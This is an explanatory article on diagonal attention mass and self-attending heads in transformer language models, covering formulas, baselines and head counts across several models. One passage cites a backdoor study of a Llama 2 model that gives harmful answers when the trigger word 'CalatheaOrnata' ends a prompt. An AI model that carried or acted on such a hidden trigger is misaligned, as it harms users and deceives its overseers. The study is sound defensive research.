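# Diagonal attention mass, self-routing heads and the depth of copying heads in language models

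## What it means for a token to attend to itself

Diagonal attention mass is the share of attention that each token, or piece of text, gives to itself in an attention head, a small component of a language model that carries information from one part of a text to another. A head with a high share moves almost no information between positions, but it still changes the model's internal state. Such heads are easy to confuse with the better-known heads that copy words from earlier in a text, partly because "copying" and "identity" can each mean several things.

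"Self-attention" means that a text attends to itself, so each word can draw on words in the same text. A word attending to itself is a special case.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next token of a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For instance, the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", as Luger, Kamath and colleagues note in *HeadVis* (2026).

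The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. The heads and the feed-forward block each compute a change and add it to the vector they read, rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum at each position the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because every layer reads from it and writes to it, while the stream does no processing. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

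Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer removes it. A token therefore does not need to attend to itself to keep its own content. A self-attending head adds its change to the content already there.

### How a head computes its output

At each position, a head uses three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to derive a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. *A Mean-Field Analysis of Multi-Head Self-Attention under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) describes the query as a search term, the keys as what the head compares it with, and the values as the information the head passes on.

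Take position i. The head scores every position j by multiplying the query at i with the key at j, number by number, and adding up the products. It divides the result by the square root of the vectors' length, which gives a score s_ij. A rule known as the causal mask then rules out every position after i, because a model that learns to predict the next token must not see it. The softmax function turns the remaining scores into shares:

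A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_ii))

These shares fill row i of the attention matrix A. Each row sums to 1, and the mask leaves only zeros above the diagonal.

Softmax makes a head's attention shares sum to 1, so the head must attend to something even when no position is useful. It also gives every visible position a share above zero, so a token always attends to itself to some degree. Suppose a token's score for itself is 4 and its score for each other visible position is 0. With three other positions, the token gives itself about 95% of its attention. With a thousand, it gives itself about 5%.

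Finally the head takes the value at each position, weights it by A_ij, adds up the results and multiplies by an output matrix, W_O. Because these steps are all linear, W_O and W_V merge into one matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. With x_j for the vector that the head reads at position j, its output at position i is

A_i1 W_OV x_1 + A_i2 W_OV x_2 + … + A_ii W_OV x_i

or, for short, the sum over j of A_ij W_OV x_j. The last term, A_ii W_OV x_i, is the part that comes from the token itself. Every head in a layer computes such a sum independently, and the layer adds all of them to the residual stream.

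The formula contains two separate computations. The query and key weights, which together form the QK circuit, determine the numbers A_ij, and so where the head attends. The value and output weights, the OV circuit, determine what the head writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment on models that have attention heads but no feed-forward blocks. If we run such a model once, record every attention matrix, and run it again with those matrices held fixed, the scores for the next token become a linear function of the input tokens (leaving normalization aside).

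A head's QK and OV circuits can do very different things. Luger and colleagues studied one such head in Claude Haiku 3.5, using a poem in which one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam". At the second token of "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit makes a rather abstract comparison, matching one "ee" sound with another, while its OV circuit does the much simpler job of reading a line break and making the model more likely to predict a line break.

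### When the attention matrix is the identity

Now suppose that A is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Every term of the sum except the last drops out. The head writes W_OV x_i, and the stream at position i goes from x_i to

x_i + W_OV x_i = (I + W_OV) x_i

where I is the identity matrix acting on a single token's vector. The head applies the same linear map at every position, one token at a time, with no communication between tokens. If x_i stays the same, someone could change or delete every other token in the text and this head's contribution at position i would not move.

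The result can still depend on context, because by the middle of a network x_i contains information that earlier heads brought in from other positions. A self-attending head transforms that information along with the rest of x_i.

The formula is slightly idealized. Models normalize each vector before a head reads it, so the x_i in W_OV x_i is a rescaled version of the vector in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that this step folds into the neighbouring weights except for one scale factor that depends on the vector, so the map is linear up to a factor per token. W_OV also reads and writes only a small part of the stream, because a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

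In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) define a head as showing diagonal attention if some fraction of the tokens attend only to themselves. They regard this as a way to switch off communication between tokens while keeping a non-zero update, and they include it in what they call a "soft attention switch". The layer then acts much like a feed-forward block, which also processes each position separately, although a single head lacks the block's nonlinear middle step.

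The other common way for a head to switch off is to attend to an attention sink. This is a position, usually the first token, that receives much attention but contributes little to the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the head attends to the marker at the start of the text, and its OV circuit shrinks the marker's vector to almost nothing. This leaves the attending token's own vector nearly unchanged, which is generally not the case when a token attends to itself.

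Diagonal attention mass is the average of the entries A_ii, and a self-routing head is one for which that average is high. "Self-routing head" is not an established term, and papers tend to refer instead to diagonal attention or to heads that attend to the current token. Some older papers use "diagonal" more broadly. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) reports a diagonal pattern in about 90% of the constant matrices used in place of its models' heads, but the pattern includes attention to neighbouring words. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019), on translation models, also counts heads that attend to the preceding or following word as diagonal heads, calling them "parallel diagonal". A head that attends only to the previous token would fit both descriptions but have a diagonal attention mass close to zero.

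Heads also don't divide neatly into those that attend to the current token and those that attend to other tokens. For example, one head in the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues attends either to the current token or to the previous one.

### Three things that go by the name of copying

The QK circuit determines whether a token attends to itself, but not what the head writes, which may be the opposite of a copy. Elhage and colleagues found heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose W_OV has large negative eigenvalues, so along certain directions these heads write the negative of what they read. The researchers tentatively suggest that the heads delete information from the residual stream to make room.

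A head may instead attend to an earlier occurrence of the same token. If "fish" appears at positions 2 and 4, such a head attends from 4 to 2. Because the positions differ, this attention falls off the diagonal. Researchers call these duplicate-token heads. They need not pass on the word itself. Ferrando and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues hypothesize that, in one task involving repeated names, the heads transmit the position of the earlier occurrence.

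The third meaning concerns the OV circuit, where the head writes out whatever it attends to, regardless of its position. A copying head is one whose output raises the model's prediction of the token or concept it attends to. "Copy-routing head" would be another name for it, but neither that nor "self-routing head" is standard. Researchers test for this property by examining the OV weights or the head's effect on predictions, because an attention matrix shows only where the head attends. Ferrando and colleagues describe heads that attend to a token and lower its score, and others that attend to "Monday" and promote "Tuesday". Either kind could be mistaken for a copying head from its attention pattern alone.

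Elhage and colleagues point out that one could treat the residual stream as an "identity attention head", with both A and W_OV equal to the identity, which would carry each token's vector forward unchanged. In such a head, the first and third meanings would coincide. They decided against treating the stream this way because it has different properties from real heads, and a trained self-routing head has no reason to have an identity matrix for W_OV.

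An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas a duplicate-token head attends to the earlier occurrence itself. The induction head then copies the token it attends to, so in the sequence A B … A it makes B a more likely prediction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* how two heads achieve this together. A previous-token head in an earlier layer writes into each position information about the token before it. The position of B therefore contains information about A, and when A appears again, the induction head's query matches that information.

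### A four-token example

The table gives invented but typical attention matrices for three heads on the text "one fish two fish", with one token per word. Each row lists the shares of attention that one position gives to positions 1 to 4.

| Attending position | Self-routing head | Previous-token head | First-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "one" | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 "fish" | 0.10, 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0 |
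| 3 "two" | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90, 0 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05, 0 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0 |
| 4 "fish" | 0.04, 0.03, 0.03, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.03, 0.02, 0.05 |

The self-routing head has a diagonal attention mass of (1 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.90) / 4 = 0.925. The other two heads each have 0.30, but most of that is an artefact. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so its entry is always 1, which adds 0.25 to any head's average over four tokens. Any measurement of diagonal mass has to account for this.

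To see what the heads write, suppose the residual stream has three numbers, one per distinct word: "one" is (1, 0, 0), "fish" is (0, 1, 0) and "two" is (0, 0, 1). Position affects only queries and keys, as in the models of Elhage and colleagues, so both occurrences of "fish" start with the same vector. The three numbers at the end are the model's scores for the three words.

The self-routing head at position 4 has a weighted sum of (0.04, 0.93, 0.03), which is nearly all "fish". If W_OV is the identity matrix, the head adds this sum to the stream, which goes from (0, 1, 0) to (0.04, 1.93, 0.03). The head is then both self-routing and copying, and it roughly doubles the score of the word that is already there. If W_OV is minus the identity and the attention matrix stays the same, the stream ends at (−0.04, 0.07, −0.03) and the score of "fish" drops almost to zero.

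The first-token head has a weighted sum of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) at position 4. If W_OV is the identity, it is a copying head that promotes "one" everywhere in the text. If W_OV instead sends the first coordinate to zero and leaves the other two alone, the head writes (0, 0.08, 0.02), a tiny change to the residual stream, and "one" becomes an attention sink.

With the identity for W_OV, the previous-token head writes (0.03, 0.07, 0.90) at position 4, and so promotes "two". An induction head would do the same there, because the word after the earlier "fish" is also the word just before the later one. The two heads differ at positions 2 and 3, where an induction head finds no earlier match. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the first token in that case and do nothing. The attention matrix of such a head would have rows 2 and 3 of the first-token head and row 4 of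 the previous-token head.

A duplicate-token head at position 4 would put its 0.90 on position 2. Given the same W_OV, its output in this toy model would be almost the same as the self-routing head's, because the two "fish" vectors are equal. They are equal only at the bottom of the network. A layer or two up, the second "fish" vector contains some information from "two" and the first does not, so a head's output starts to depend on which one it reads.

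## How diagonal attention mass is measured

For one head and one text of n tokens, the formula for diagonal attention mass is

D = (A_11 + A_22 + … + A_nn) / n

Each of the n rows sums to 1, so D is also the fraction of the head's total attention that falls on the diagonal. D is measured for one head on one text, and averaging it over many texts gives a score for the head.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call the result of this formula "mean token-to-self attention" in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence programme on AI models with hidden backdoors. They applied the formula to all 1,024 heads of a Llama 2 model that gives harmful answers when a secret word ends the prompt.

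### From a text to a score

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose texts similar to what the model normally reads, and cut them to the same length.
2. Run the model on each text and extract every head's attention matrix, after the softmax.
3. Average the diagonal of each matrix.
4. Average the results over the texts, so that each head has one score.
5. Compare the scores with a baseline, and decide how high a score makes a head self-routing.

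The choice and number of texts both affect the result. For instance, a head that matches equal tokens spreads its attention over every copy of a repeated word, which lowers D on repetitive text. Reese and colleagues compared the layers of their model on one short exchange, in which a user asks for help robbing a bank and the model replies. Súkeník and colleagues used 50 sequences of 256 tokens from four datasets of simple stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia and Python code.

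Storage is rarely a problem, because a program can discard the attention shares that lie off the diagonal as it goes. A model with 1,024 heads produces about a billion attention shares for a text of 1,024 tokens, but only about a million of them lie on a diagonal.

Some researchers want scores for words rather than tokens. Reese and colleagues therefore merged the pieces of split words before averaging. To keep the sum of every row at 1, one has to add up the attention that the pieces of a word receive and average the attention that they give. (Their description of the method has these two operations the wrong way round, but their discussion of the results fits the correct order.)

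When a word's tokens are merged, the diagonal also includes attention between those tokens. The secret word in the study, "CalatheaOrnata", consists of seven tokens. In a head where every token attends only to the previous one, six of the seven attend to another token of the same word. The merged word would then give 6/7, or 86%, of its attention to itself, although none of its tokens attends to itself.

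D is meaningful only if the model's mask lets each position attend to itself, as the usual causal mask does. A strict causal mask blocks position i as well as later positions, so every A_ii is zero. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) uses the strict mask in its main derivation and treats the usual one in an appendix.

The threshold for calling a head diagonal is a matter of choice. Súkeník and colleagues require at least 40% of the head's attention mass to lie on the main diagonal, and they use the same cut-off for sinks. For heads that mix two patterns, they require the two together to hold at least 60% of the mass, with the smaller pattern making up at least 10% of that combined amount. A head with 50% of its mass on the first token and 30% on the diagonal is a sink head by the 40% rule, not a diagonal one, even though most of its remaining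 mass is on the diagonal.

### The baseline under a causal mask

A score means little until we know what a head with no preference would get. Suppose a head gives equal attention to every position it can see. Position i can see i positions, so each of them gets 1/i, including position i itself. The diagonal entries are therefore 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their average is

D = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n = H_n / n

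where H_n stands for the sum in brackets, the nth harmonic number. H_n grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n, so the baseline falls almost in proportion to the length of the text. In a model without a causal mask, every position sees all n positions and the baseline is simply 1/n.

The table gives this baseline for four text lengths, with and without row 1. It also gives the diagonal attention mass of the example head from the introduction, which has a real preference for the current token. In that head, a token's score is always 4 for itself and 0 for every other position.

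| Tokens in the text | Uniform head | Uniform head, without row 1 | Head with a self-score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.37 |
| 1,024 | 0.0073 | 0.0064 | 0.16 |

On very short texts, then, a high D is almost no evidence that a head favours the current token. A uniform head passes the 40% threshold of Súkeník and colleagues on any text of up to six tokens. At 256 tokens, the length of their sequences, the threshold is about 17 times the uniform baseline, so a head that passes it clearly favours the current token.

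Row 1 always contributes 1 to the sum, so D can never fall below 1/n. We can remove this contribution by averaging over rows 2 to n only:

D′ = (nD − 1) / (n − 1)

In the four-token example from the introduction, this correction lowers the scores of the previous-token head and the first-token head from 0.30 to 0.07, but the self-routing head's score only from 0.925 to 0.90. On texts of a thousand tokens the correction is tiny in absolute terms, but it can still matter because many heads have tiny scores. Row 1 accounts for about 13% of the uniform baseline at that length.

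The correction matters for the results of Reese and colleagues, who report that tokens give about 5.5% of their attention to themselves and about 4% to the previous token, with little difference between layers. Their exchange has about thirty words after merging, so row 1 alone supplies more than 3 of the 5.5 percentage points. Without it, the figure drops to about 2%. The average head in their model gives less attention to the current word than a uniform head, which would score about 13% on a text of that length.

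The 4% has a similar problem. Their formula for attention to the previous token is

(A_21 + A_32 + … + A_n,n−1) / (n − 1)

which leaves out row 1, because the first token has no predecessor. But the token before the second one is the first token, the usual sink. If the second token gives nearly all its attention to the sink, that single entry supplies most of the 4%. The two percentages therefore can't show whether the heads attend more to the current word or to the previous one.

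### Text length and sinks

The last column of the table describes a head whose preference never changes, yet its score D falls from 0.52 at 128 tokens to 0.37 at 256. With a threshold of 40%, the head would count as self-routing at 128 tokens but not at 256. Dividing by the baseline does not solve this, because the ratio rises with length, from about 12 at 128 tokens to about 22 at 1,024. Scores from studies that used different text lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

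A rough conversion exists. Meng, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *STILL*, a method for making trained language models cheaper to run on long texts, relate the share p that a token gives itself within a window of w tokens to the share it would give itself among N tokens:

share among N tokens = 1 / (1 + (N/w)(1/p − 1))

A token that gives itself half of its attention in a 64-token context would give itself only about 6% in a 1,024-token context. The formula assumes that the other tokens' scores are drawn independently from one distribution. The assumption fails when a head favours nearby tokens or an attention sink, as real heads can.

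Sinks lower D in a different way. If a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, at most 10% remains for the diagonal. One can instead divide by the non-sink mass, the attention left after removing the sink's share. With the first token as the only sink, this gives

D_ns = (A_22 + … + A_nn) / ((1 − A_21) + … + (1 − A_n1))

Row 1 must be excluded because its only entry is attention to the sink, so its non-sink mass is zero. In the four-token example, D_ns is 0.96 for the self-routing head, 0.10 for the previous-token head and 0.67 for the first-token head. The last two heads had the same D′ but differ widely in D_ns. The first-token head has very little attention on the diagonal, but that is most of its attention outside the sink.

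D is the share of all attention that stays at its own position, whereas D_ns is the share of non-sink attention that does. D_ns can therefore be high even when a head sends almost all its attention to the sink. Part of the first-token head's 0.67 is also an artefact, because position 2 can see only the sink and itself, so all of its non-sink attention must lie on the diagonal. Without row 2, the score drops to 0.50.

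The order of averaging also matters. Suppose one token sends 99% of its attention to the sink and 1% to itself, while another sends none to the sink and 10% to itself. Summing self-attention and non-sink attention over both tokens before dividing, as in the formula above, gives 0.11 / 1.01, or about 0.11. Computing a ratio for each token and then averaging gives (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55, because the token with only 1% of its attention outside the sink counts as much as the one with 100% outside it. Summing first is usually safer.

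Another option is to keep D as it is and leave sink heads out of the count. Súkeník and colleagues do this for Llama 3.1 8B, where diagonal heads make up 0.6% of all heads but more than 10% of non-sink heads.

### Diagonality and parallel diagonals

Some measures with similar names also count attention to nearby positions. Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, wanted to know whether a speech recognizer could do without attention in its upper layers. They defined a score that they call diagonality. For each row i, it starts from the average distance between position i and the positions it attends to, and divides this by the largest possible distance:

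C_i = 1 − (A_i1 |i − 1| + … + A_in |i − n|) / max(|i − 1|, …, |i − n|)

Diagonality is the average of C_i over all rows. In a matrix with five rows, a first row of (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) has a C_1 of 1, a first row of (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) has a C_1 of 0, and a uniform first row has a C_1 of 0.5.

A first row of (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) puts no attention on the diagonal but still has a C_1 of 0.75, and attention one position off the diagonal scores even higher in longer sequences. With 100 positions, a head in which every position after the first attends only to the one before it has a diagonality of about 0.99 but a diagonal attention mass of 0.01. The baseline for a uniform head also differs. The recognizer's encoder has no causal mask, and on a long recording a uniform head has a diagonality of about 0.56, so a value of 0.6 indicates almost no preference for the diagonal.

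Measuring distance makes sense for speech, where the sounds that matter for a letter lie close together in time and neighbouring positions cover overlapping or adjacent slices of audio. The measure is unsuitable for testing whether a head moves information between tokens, because a head that always reads the previous position scores nearly as high as one that reads only its own. It also gives odd results under a causal mask, where position 2 of a long text can reach back only one step, so its C_2 is close to 1 whatever it attends to.

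It is possible to keep the current token and its neighbours apart by averaging each parallel diagonal separately. For an offset of k positions,

D_k = (A_k+1,1 + A_k+2,2 + … + A_n,n−k) / (n − k)

D_0 is diagonal attention mass, and D_1 is the formula Reese and colleagues use for attention to the previous token. Computing D_k for every offset k shows how a head's attention is spread across distances, and the k with the highest value is the distance at which the head attends most.

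In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads have their highest average on the diagonal for the previous token. This criterion is very loose, because it requires only that D_1 be larger than the other averages. A head could meet it with 6% of its attention on the previous token and 5% on the current one. The ratio of the second-highest average to the highest shows how clear the preference is. For head 11 in layer 4 (counting both from 0), the ratio is 0.01, so every other diagonal has a far lower average than the one for the previous token. For two other strong previous-token heads, the ratio is about 0.33.

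The same procedure would identify self-routing heads as those with their peak at k = 0, but one has to account for two biases. D_0 includes the guaranteed 1 from row 1, which favors it over D_1 on short texts. The diagonals also get shorter as k grows, and the last contains only A_n1, the attention from the last token to the first. A sink head has a very high value there, so one should exclude either the shortest diagonals or the first column.

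### What the average hides

Súkeník and colleagues define diagonal attention by the tokens that attend only to themselves, but they apply their 40% threshold to the attention mass of the whole head, and the two measures can give different results.

Two heads can both have a D of 0.30 on a long text but distribute their attention differently. In one, every token puts 30% of its attention on itself and spreads the rest over earlier tokens. In the other, 30% of the tokens attend almost entirely to themselves and the remaining 70% hardly attend to themselves. Only the second head stops almost all information from reaching certain tokens from earlier ones, and it works normally for the rest. The two heads have the same value in a table of head averages, and a 40% threshold excludes both.

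A simple remedy is to report the average alongside either a histogram of the diagonal entries or the fraction of tokens whose A_ii exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.9. The cut-off is needed because softmax never gives a token after the first an A_ii of exactly 1. Averaging over texts can hide a similar split, for example if a head attends to the current token in program code but not in prose.

There is some evidence that self-attention is concentrated on a minority of tokens. Meng and colleagues computed a score that rises with a token's attention to itself. In the heads they plotted, most tokens scored near zero and a few scored high. The high-scoring tokens included many negations ("not", "never"), modal verbs ("would", "may") and quantifiers ("all", "nothing"). If this holds for most heads, a head can have a low D and still have strong self-attention on these words.

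D also does not measure the size of the head's output. A token's attention may be 90% on itself while its value vector is so small that the head adds almost nothing.

### Diagonal attention as a way to choose tokens

Meng and colleagues also tested whether a token's attention to itself helps predict which tokens a model will need later in a text. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. Their method keeps full attention for the most recent tokens and a small selection of older ones, and compresses the rest into a running summary. Each head needs a rule for choosing which older tokens to keep.

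Their rule, the Self-Saliency Score, measures how much a token's attention changes when it can no longer attend to itself. For each token, they compute the attention shares over a window of recent tokens in two ways. The shares a_j come from the usual calculation. For the shares b_j, they remove the token itself and rescale the others so that they sum to 1. The score is

Score = sum over j of a_j log((a_j + ε) / (b_j + ε))

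where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

This is close to being a function of diagonal attention alone. Let p be the share that the token gives itself within the window. Every other share in a is then (1 − p) times the corresponding share in b, so the other tokens together contribute (1 − p) log(1 − p). The token's own b_j is zero, and its term is about p log(p/ε). In total,

Score ≈ p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

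The slope of this expression is log(p / (ε(1 − p))), which is positive when p is larger than about ε. So for a tiny ε, the score ranks tokens in the same order as p, and the two rules should select the same tokens.

The experiments only partly support this. The researchers replaced the score with the plain diagonal share and left the rest of the method unchanged. On six short-text benchmarks of common sense and general knowledge, the average fell only from 72.5 to 72.0. They also tested a retrieval task in which the model has to find one item in a long stretch of irrelevant text, with each head's cache limited to 128 tokens. The table shows the accuracy in per cent for texts of about 500 and 1,000 tokens.

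| Rule for keeping tokens | 0.5K tokens | 1K tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Saliency Score | 63.2 | 22.0 | 42.6 |
| Diagonal attention | 35.6 | 10.6 | 23.1 |
| Score for itself before the softmax | 35.4 | 10.2 | 22.8 |
| Length of the key vector | 18.6 | 7.1 | 12.9 |
| Random choice | 18.6 | 7.0 | 12.8 |

The near-tie on short texts is weak evidence for diagonal attention. Those tasks seldom depend on distant tokens, as Meng and colleagues point out, and the comparison has no random baseline to show how low a bad choice would score. The retrieval results are more informative. Diagonal attention finds the item nearly twice as often as random choice, so a token's attention to itself carries some information about its later usefulness. But diagonal attention finds the item only about half as often as the Self-Saliency Score does.

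Meng and colleagues attribute the gap to the constant ε. When p is about as small as ε, the approximation above fails. The score then depends on how the removal changes the whole set of attention shares, so two tokens with equally small diagonal shares can have different scores. Such tokens may matter because the method keeps a fixed number of tokens from each chunk of text, including chunks in which no token attends to itself much. Repeating the experiment with different values of ε would test this explanation.

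## How common self-routing heads are, and in which layers

In the three language models for which researchers have published a count, between 0.6% and 9.5% of heads put at least 40% of their attention on the current token (the diagonal). In a fourth model, Mistral-7B, 7.2% of non-sink attention, pooled across all heads, goes to the current token. The evidence on which layers contain these heads is weaker, consisting mostly of descriptions without numbers and older results from models without a causal mask.

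### Head counts in three models

Súkeník and colleagues report the percentage of heads that pass their 40% threshold on their 256-token samples of text and code. The table converts these percentages into numbers of heads, using the size of each model.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Share of diagonal heads | Number of diagonal heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 × 16 = 384 | 6% | about 23 |
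| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 × 32 = 1,024 | 0.6% | about 6 |
| Gemma 7B | 28 × 16 = 448 | 9.5% | about 43 |

Llama's six or so diagonal heads are more than 10% of its non-sink heads, so the model has at most about 60 non-sink heads. By the same 40% rule, at least 94% of its heads are sink heads. Diagonal heads are rare in Llama, but so are all heads that do not mainly attend to the first token.

All three models were tested with the same texts, length and threshold, so the method alone can't explain why Gemma's share is sixteen times Llama's. Size doesn't explain it either, because Gemma and Llama are about equally large, and GPT-2 medium, with less than a twentieth of their parameters, falls between them. Súkeník and colleagues argue that a sink is usually easier for a model to represent than a diagonal. This fits the general rarity of diagonal heads but doesn't by itself explain the gap between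 Llama and Gemma.

All these counts apply to texts of 256 tokens. If a token gives itself 40% of its attention at that length and spreads the rest over all other tokens, it would give itself only about 8% in a text of 2,048 tokens, by the conversion formula of Meng and colleagues. A head that sends the rest of its attention to a sink would lose much less, because a longer text does not add sinks. At the text lengths people now use with these models, the number of diagonal heads could therefore be much lower, and the ranking of the models could change.

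A count of heads is useful only if each head behaves in much the same way from one text to the next, and some evidence suggests that heads do. Súkeník and colleagues looked at examples of sink and diagonal heads from several pretrained models and saw almost no change in the type of pattern between texts. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of which heads one can remove from a model, describes the same stability in Gemma-3-4B. Both observations come from looking at attention maps, so smaller changes could still push a head with 38% or 42% of its attention on the diagonal across the threshold.

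### Pooled attention in Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B to find out what the model reads from distant text. He recorded the attention from 102,400 positions in 100 windows of 2,048 tokens, taken from four novels. For each head and position, he sorted the attention by where it landed, for instance on the current token, the previous token or an earlier occurrence of the current token.

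He first removed the sinks, which he defines broadly to include the first 64 positions of each window, all newlines, and any position that receives more than 5% of the window's attention. Together they hold about 60% of all attention. The table shows how much of the remaining 40% goes to nearby tokens. The last column divides each share by the number of positions in the band.

| Position attended to | Share of non-sink attention | Average per position |
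|---|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% | 0.3% |

In Oskin's results, the current and previous tokens receive noticeably more attention than the rest, and the previous token receives slightly more than the current one. Oskin excludes the first token, so these two values can be compared, unlike the two percentages from Reese and colleagues.

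Most of the other non-sink attention goes to tokens at least 65 positions back, with 18.4% on content words and 17.3% on function tokens such as commas and articles. Earlier occurrences of the current token receive 1.5%, and the tokens just before those occurrences receive 1.0%. The current token receives nearly five times as much attention as all its earlier occurrences combined. That ratio depends on the text, because many words in a novel have no earlier occurrence within 2,048 tokens, while every word can attend to itself.

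Sinks hold 60% of the attention, so 7.2% of the remainder is only about 2.9% of the total. This is still at least seven times the 0.4% that a head with uniform attention would give its own position in a text of that length. The model as a whole clearly attends more to the current token than uniform attention would, but far less than the term "self-routing" suggests.

### Why a pooled share is not a count of heads

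The 7.2% for Mistral can't be meaningfully compared with the 6% for GPT-2 medium and the 9.5% for Gemma, because the figures mix two measures. One is a count of the heads that specialize in the current token, and the other is the pooled share of attention that stays at its own position, whichever heads it comes from.

Models with the same pooled share can have different numbers of self-routing heads. Suppose all 1,024 heads have the same amount of non-sink attention. If every head gave 7.2% of it to the current token, the model would have no self-routing heads. The pooled share would also be about 7.2% if 74 heads gave all of it to the current token and the other 950 gave none.

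Oskin also ranked the operations within each head, and his results put Mistral much closer to the first case. The current token is the leading destination in 69 heads (6.7%), the previous token in 214, the band from 17 to 64 tokens back in 208, and distant content words in 490. But the leading operation holds only 23% of the non-sink attention in the median head, so leading is a weak criterion. Oskin classes one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and the remaining 1,005 as diffuse, so at least 50 of the 69 heads led by the current token are diffuse.

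Few of the 69 heads are therefore likely to meet the 40% threshold of Súkeník and colleagues, which applies to all attention, including attention to sinks. If a head has 60% of its attention on sinks and 23% of the rest on the current token, its diagonal attention mass is about 0.09. Llama 3.1 8B also has 1,024 heads, but its six self-routing heads are not directly comparable with the 69 heads in Mistral.

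Because the pooled share is 7.2%, heads that give at least 40% of their non-sink attention to the current token can hold at most 7.2 / 40, or 18%, of all non-sink attention in the model. The proportion of heads that do this could be higher, because heads differ greatly in how much non-sink attention they have. In Mistral, 323 heads hold half of it, while the 164 heads with the least hold only 5% together. A head that sends nearly all its attention to the sink barely affects the pooled share, even if the rest stays entirely on the diagonal.

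Estimating a pooled share from a count of heads is even harder. Gemma's diagonal heads put at least 3.8% of the model's attention on the diagonal (9.5% × 0.40), and the corresponding minimum for Llama is 0.24%. The heads below the threshold could add almost nothing or many times these amounts.

### Depth in causal language models

Súkeník and colleagues report their counts as totals for whole models. Oskin breaks his census down by depth, but he combines the current token, the previous token and the nearby bands into one category. This category holds between 48% and 57% of non-sink attention in every group of layers. The current token accounts for only about a seventh of it, so attention to the current token could double or vanish from one group to the next while attention to other nearby tokens made up the difference.

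His figures for sinks vary far more between layers. Counting layers from 0, the sinks hold 84% of all attention in layer 2 but only 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13. This variation alone would make diagonal attention mass change with depth. If every layer gave the current token the same 7.2% of its non-sink attention, the diagonal would hold about 1.2% of all attention in layer 2 and about 4.5% in layers 0 and 13. A plot of raw diagonal attention would then dip at layer 2, even though the current token's share of non-sink attention was the same in every layer. Separating the effect of sinks from the heads' preference for the current token requires both the raw measure and the one divided by non-sink mass, layer by layer.

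*Exclusive Self Attention* (Zhai, 2026) plots the raw measure for each layer of a 24-layer language model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. Each value is the diagonal averaged over all heads in the layer and over 1,024 training sequences of 2,048 tokens. The text gives no values and describes attention to the current position only as "relatively high". The uniform baseline at this length is 0.4%, so even an average of 2% would be relatively high.

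Zhai reports a trend with depth for a different quantity, the similarity in direction between a head's output at each position and the value vector of the token at that position. This similarity increases in later layers. Greater attention to the current token could explain the increase, but so could similarity between the value vectors of different tokens, and Zhai finds that these vectors do tend to resemble each other.

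A simple case shows how strong this second effect can be. Let all value vectors have length 1 and let any two of them have cosine similarity c. A token gives itself a share p of its attention and spreads the rest evenly over a very large number of other tokens. The similarity between the head's output and the token's own value vector is then

(p + (1 − p)c) / √(p² + (1 − p²)c)

With p fixed at 5%, the result is 0.53 if c is 0.2 and 0.74 if c is 0.5. With no attention on the diagonal, the results would be 0.45 and 0.71, respectively. The rise Zhai observed is therefore compatible with diagonal attention that grows with depth, stays constant or falls.

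*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* is the most explicit about depth, but it describes attention maps visually and gives no counts. It sorts the heads of Gemma-3-4B into four patterns: sink, diagonal, uniform and random. Uniform heads, which mix information from the whole text, are mainly in the lower layers, such as layer 2. Deeper layers contain more sink and diagonal heads, and these two types together make up a large majority of all heads. The study treats both as ways for a head to dispose of unneeded attention, though for diagonal heads this is only a hypothesis.

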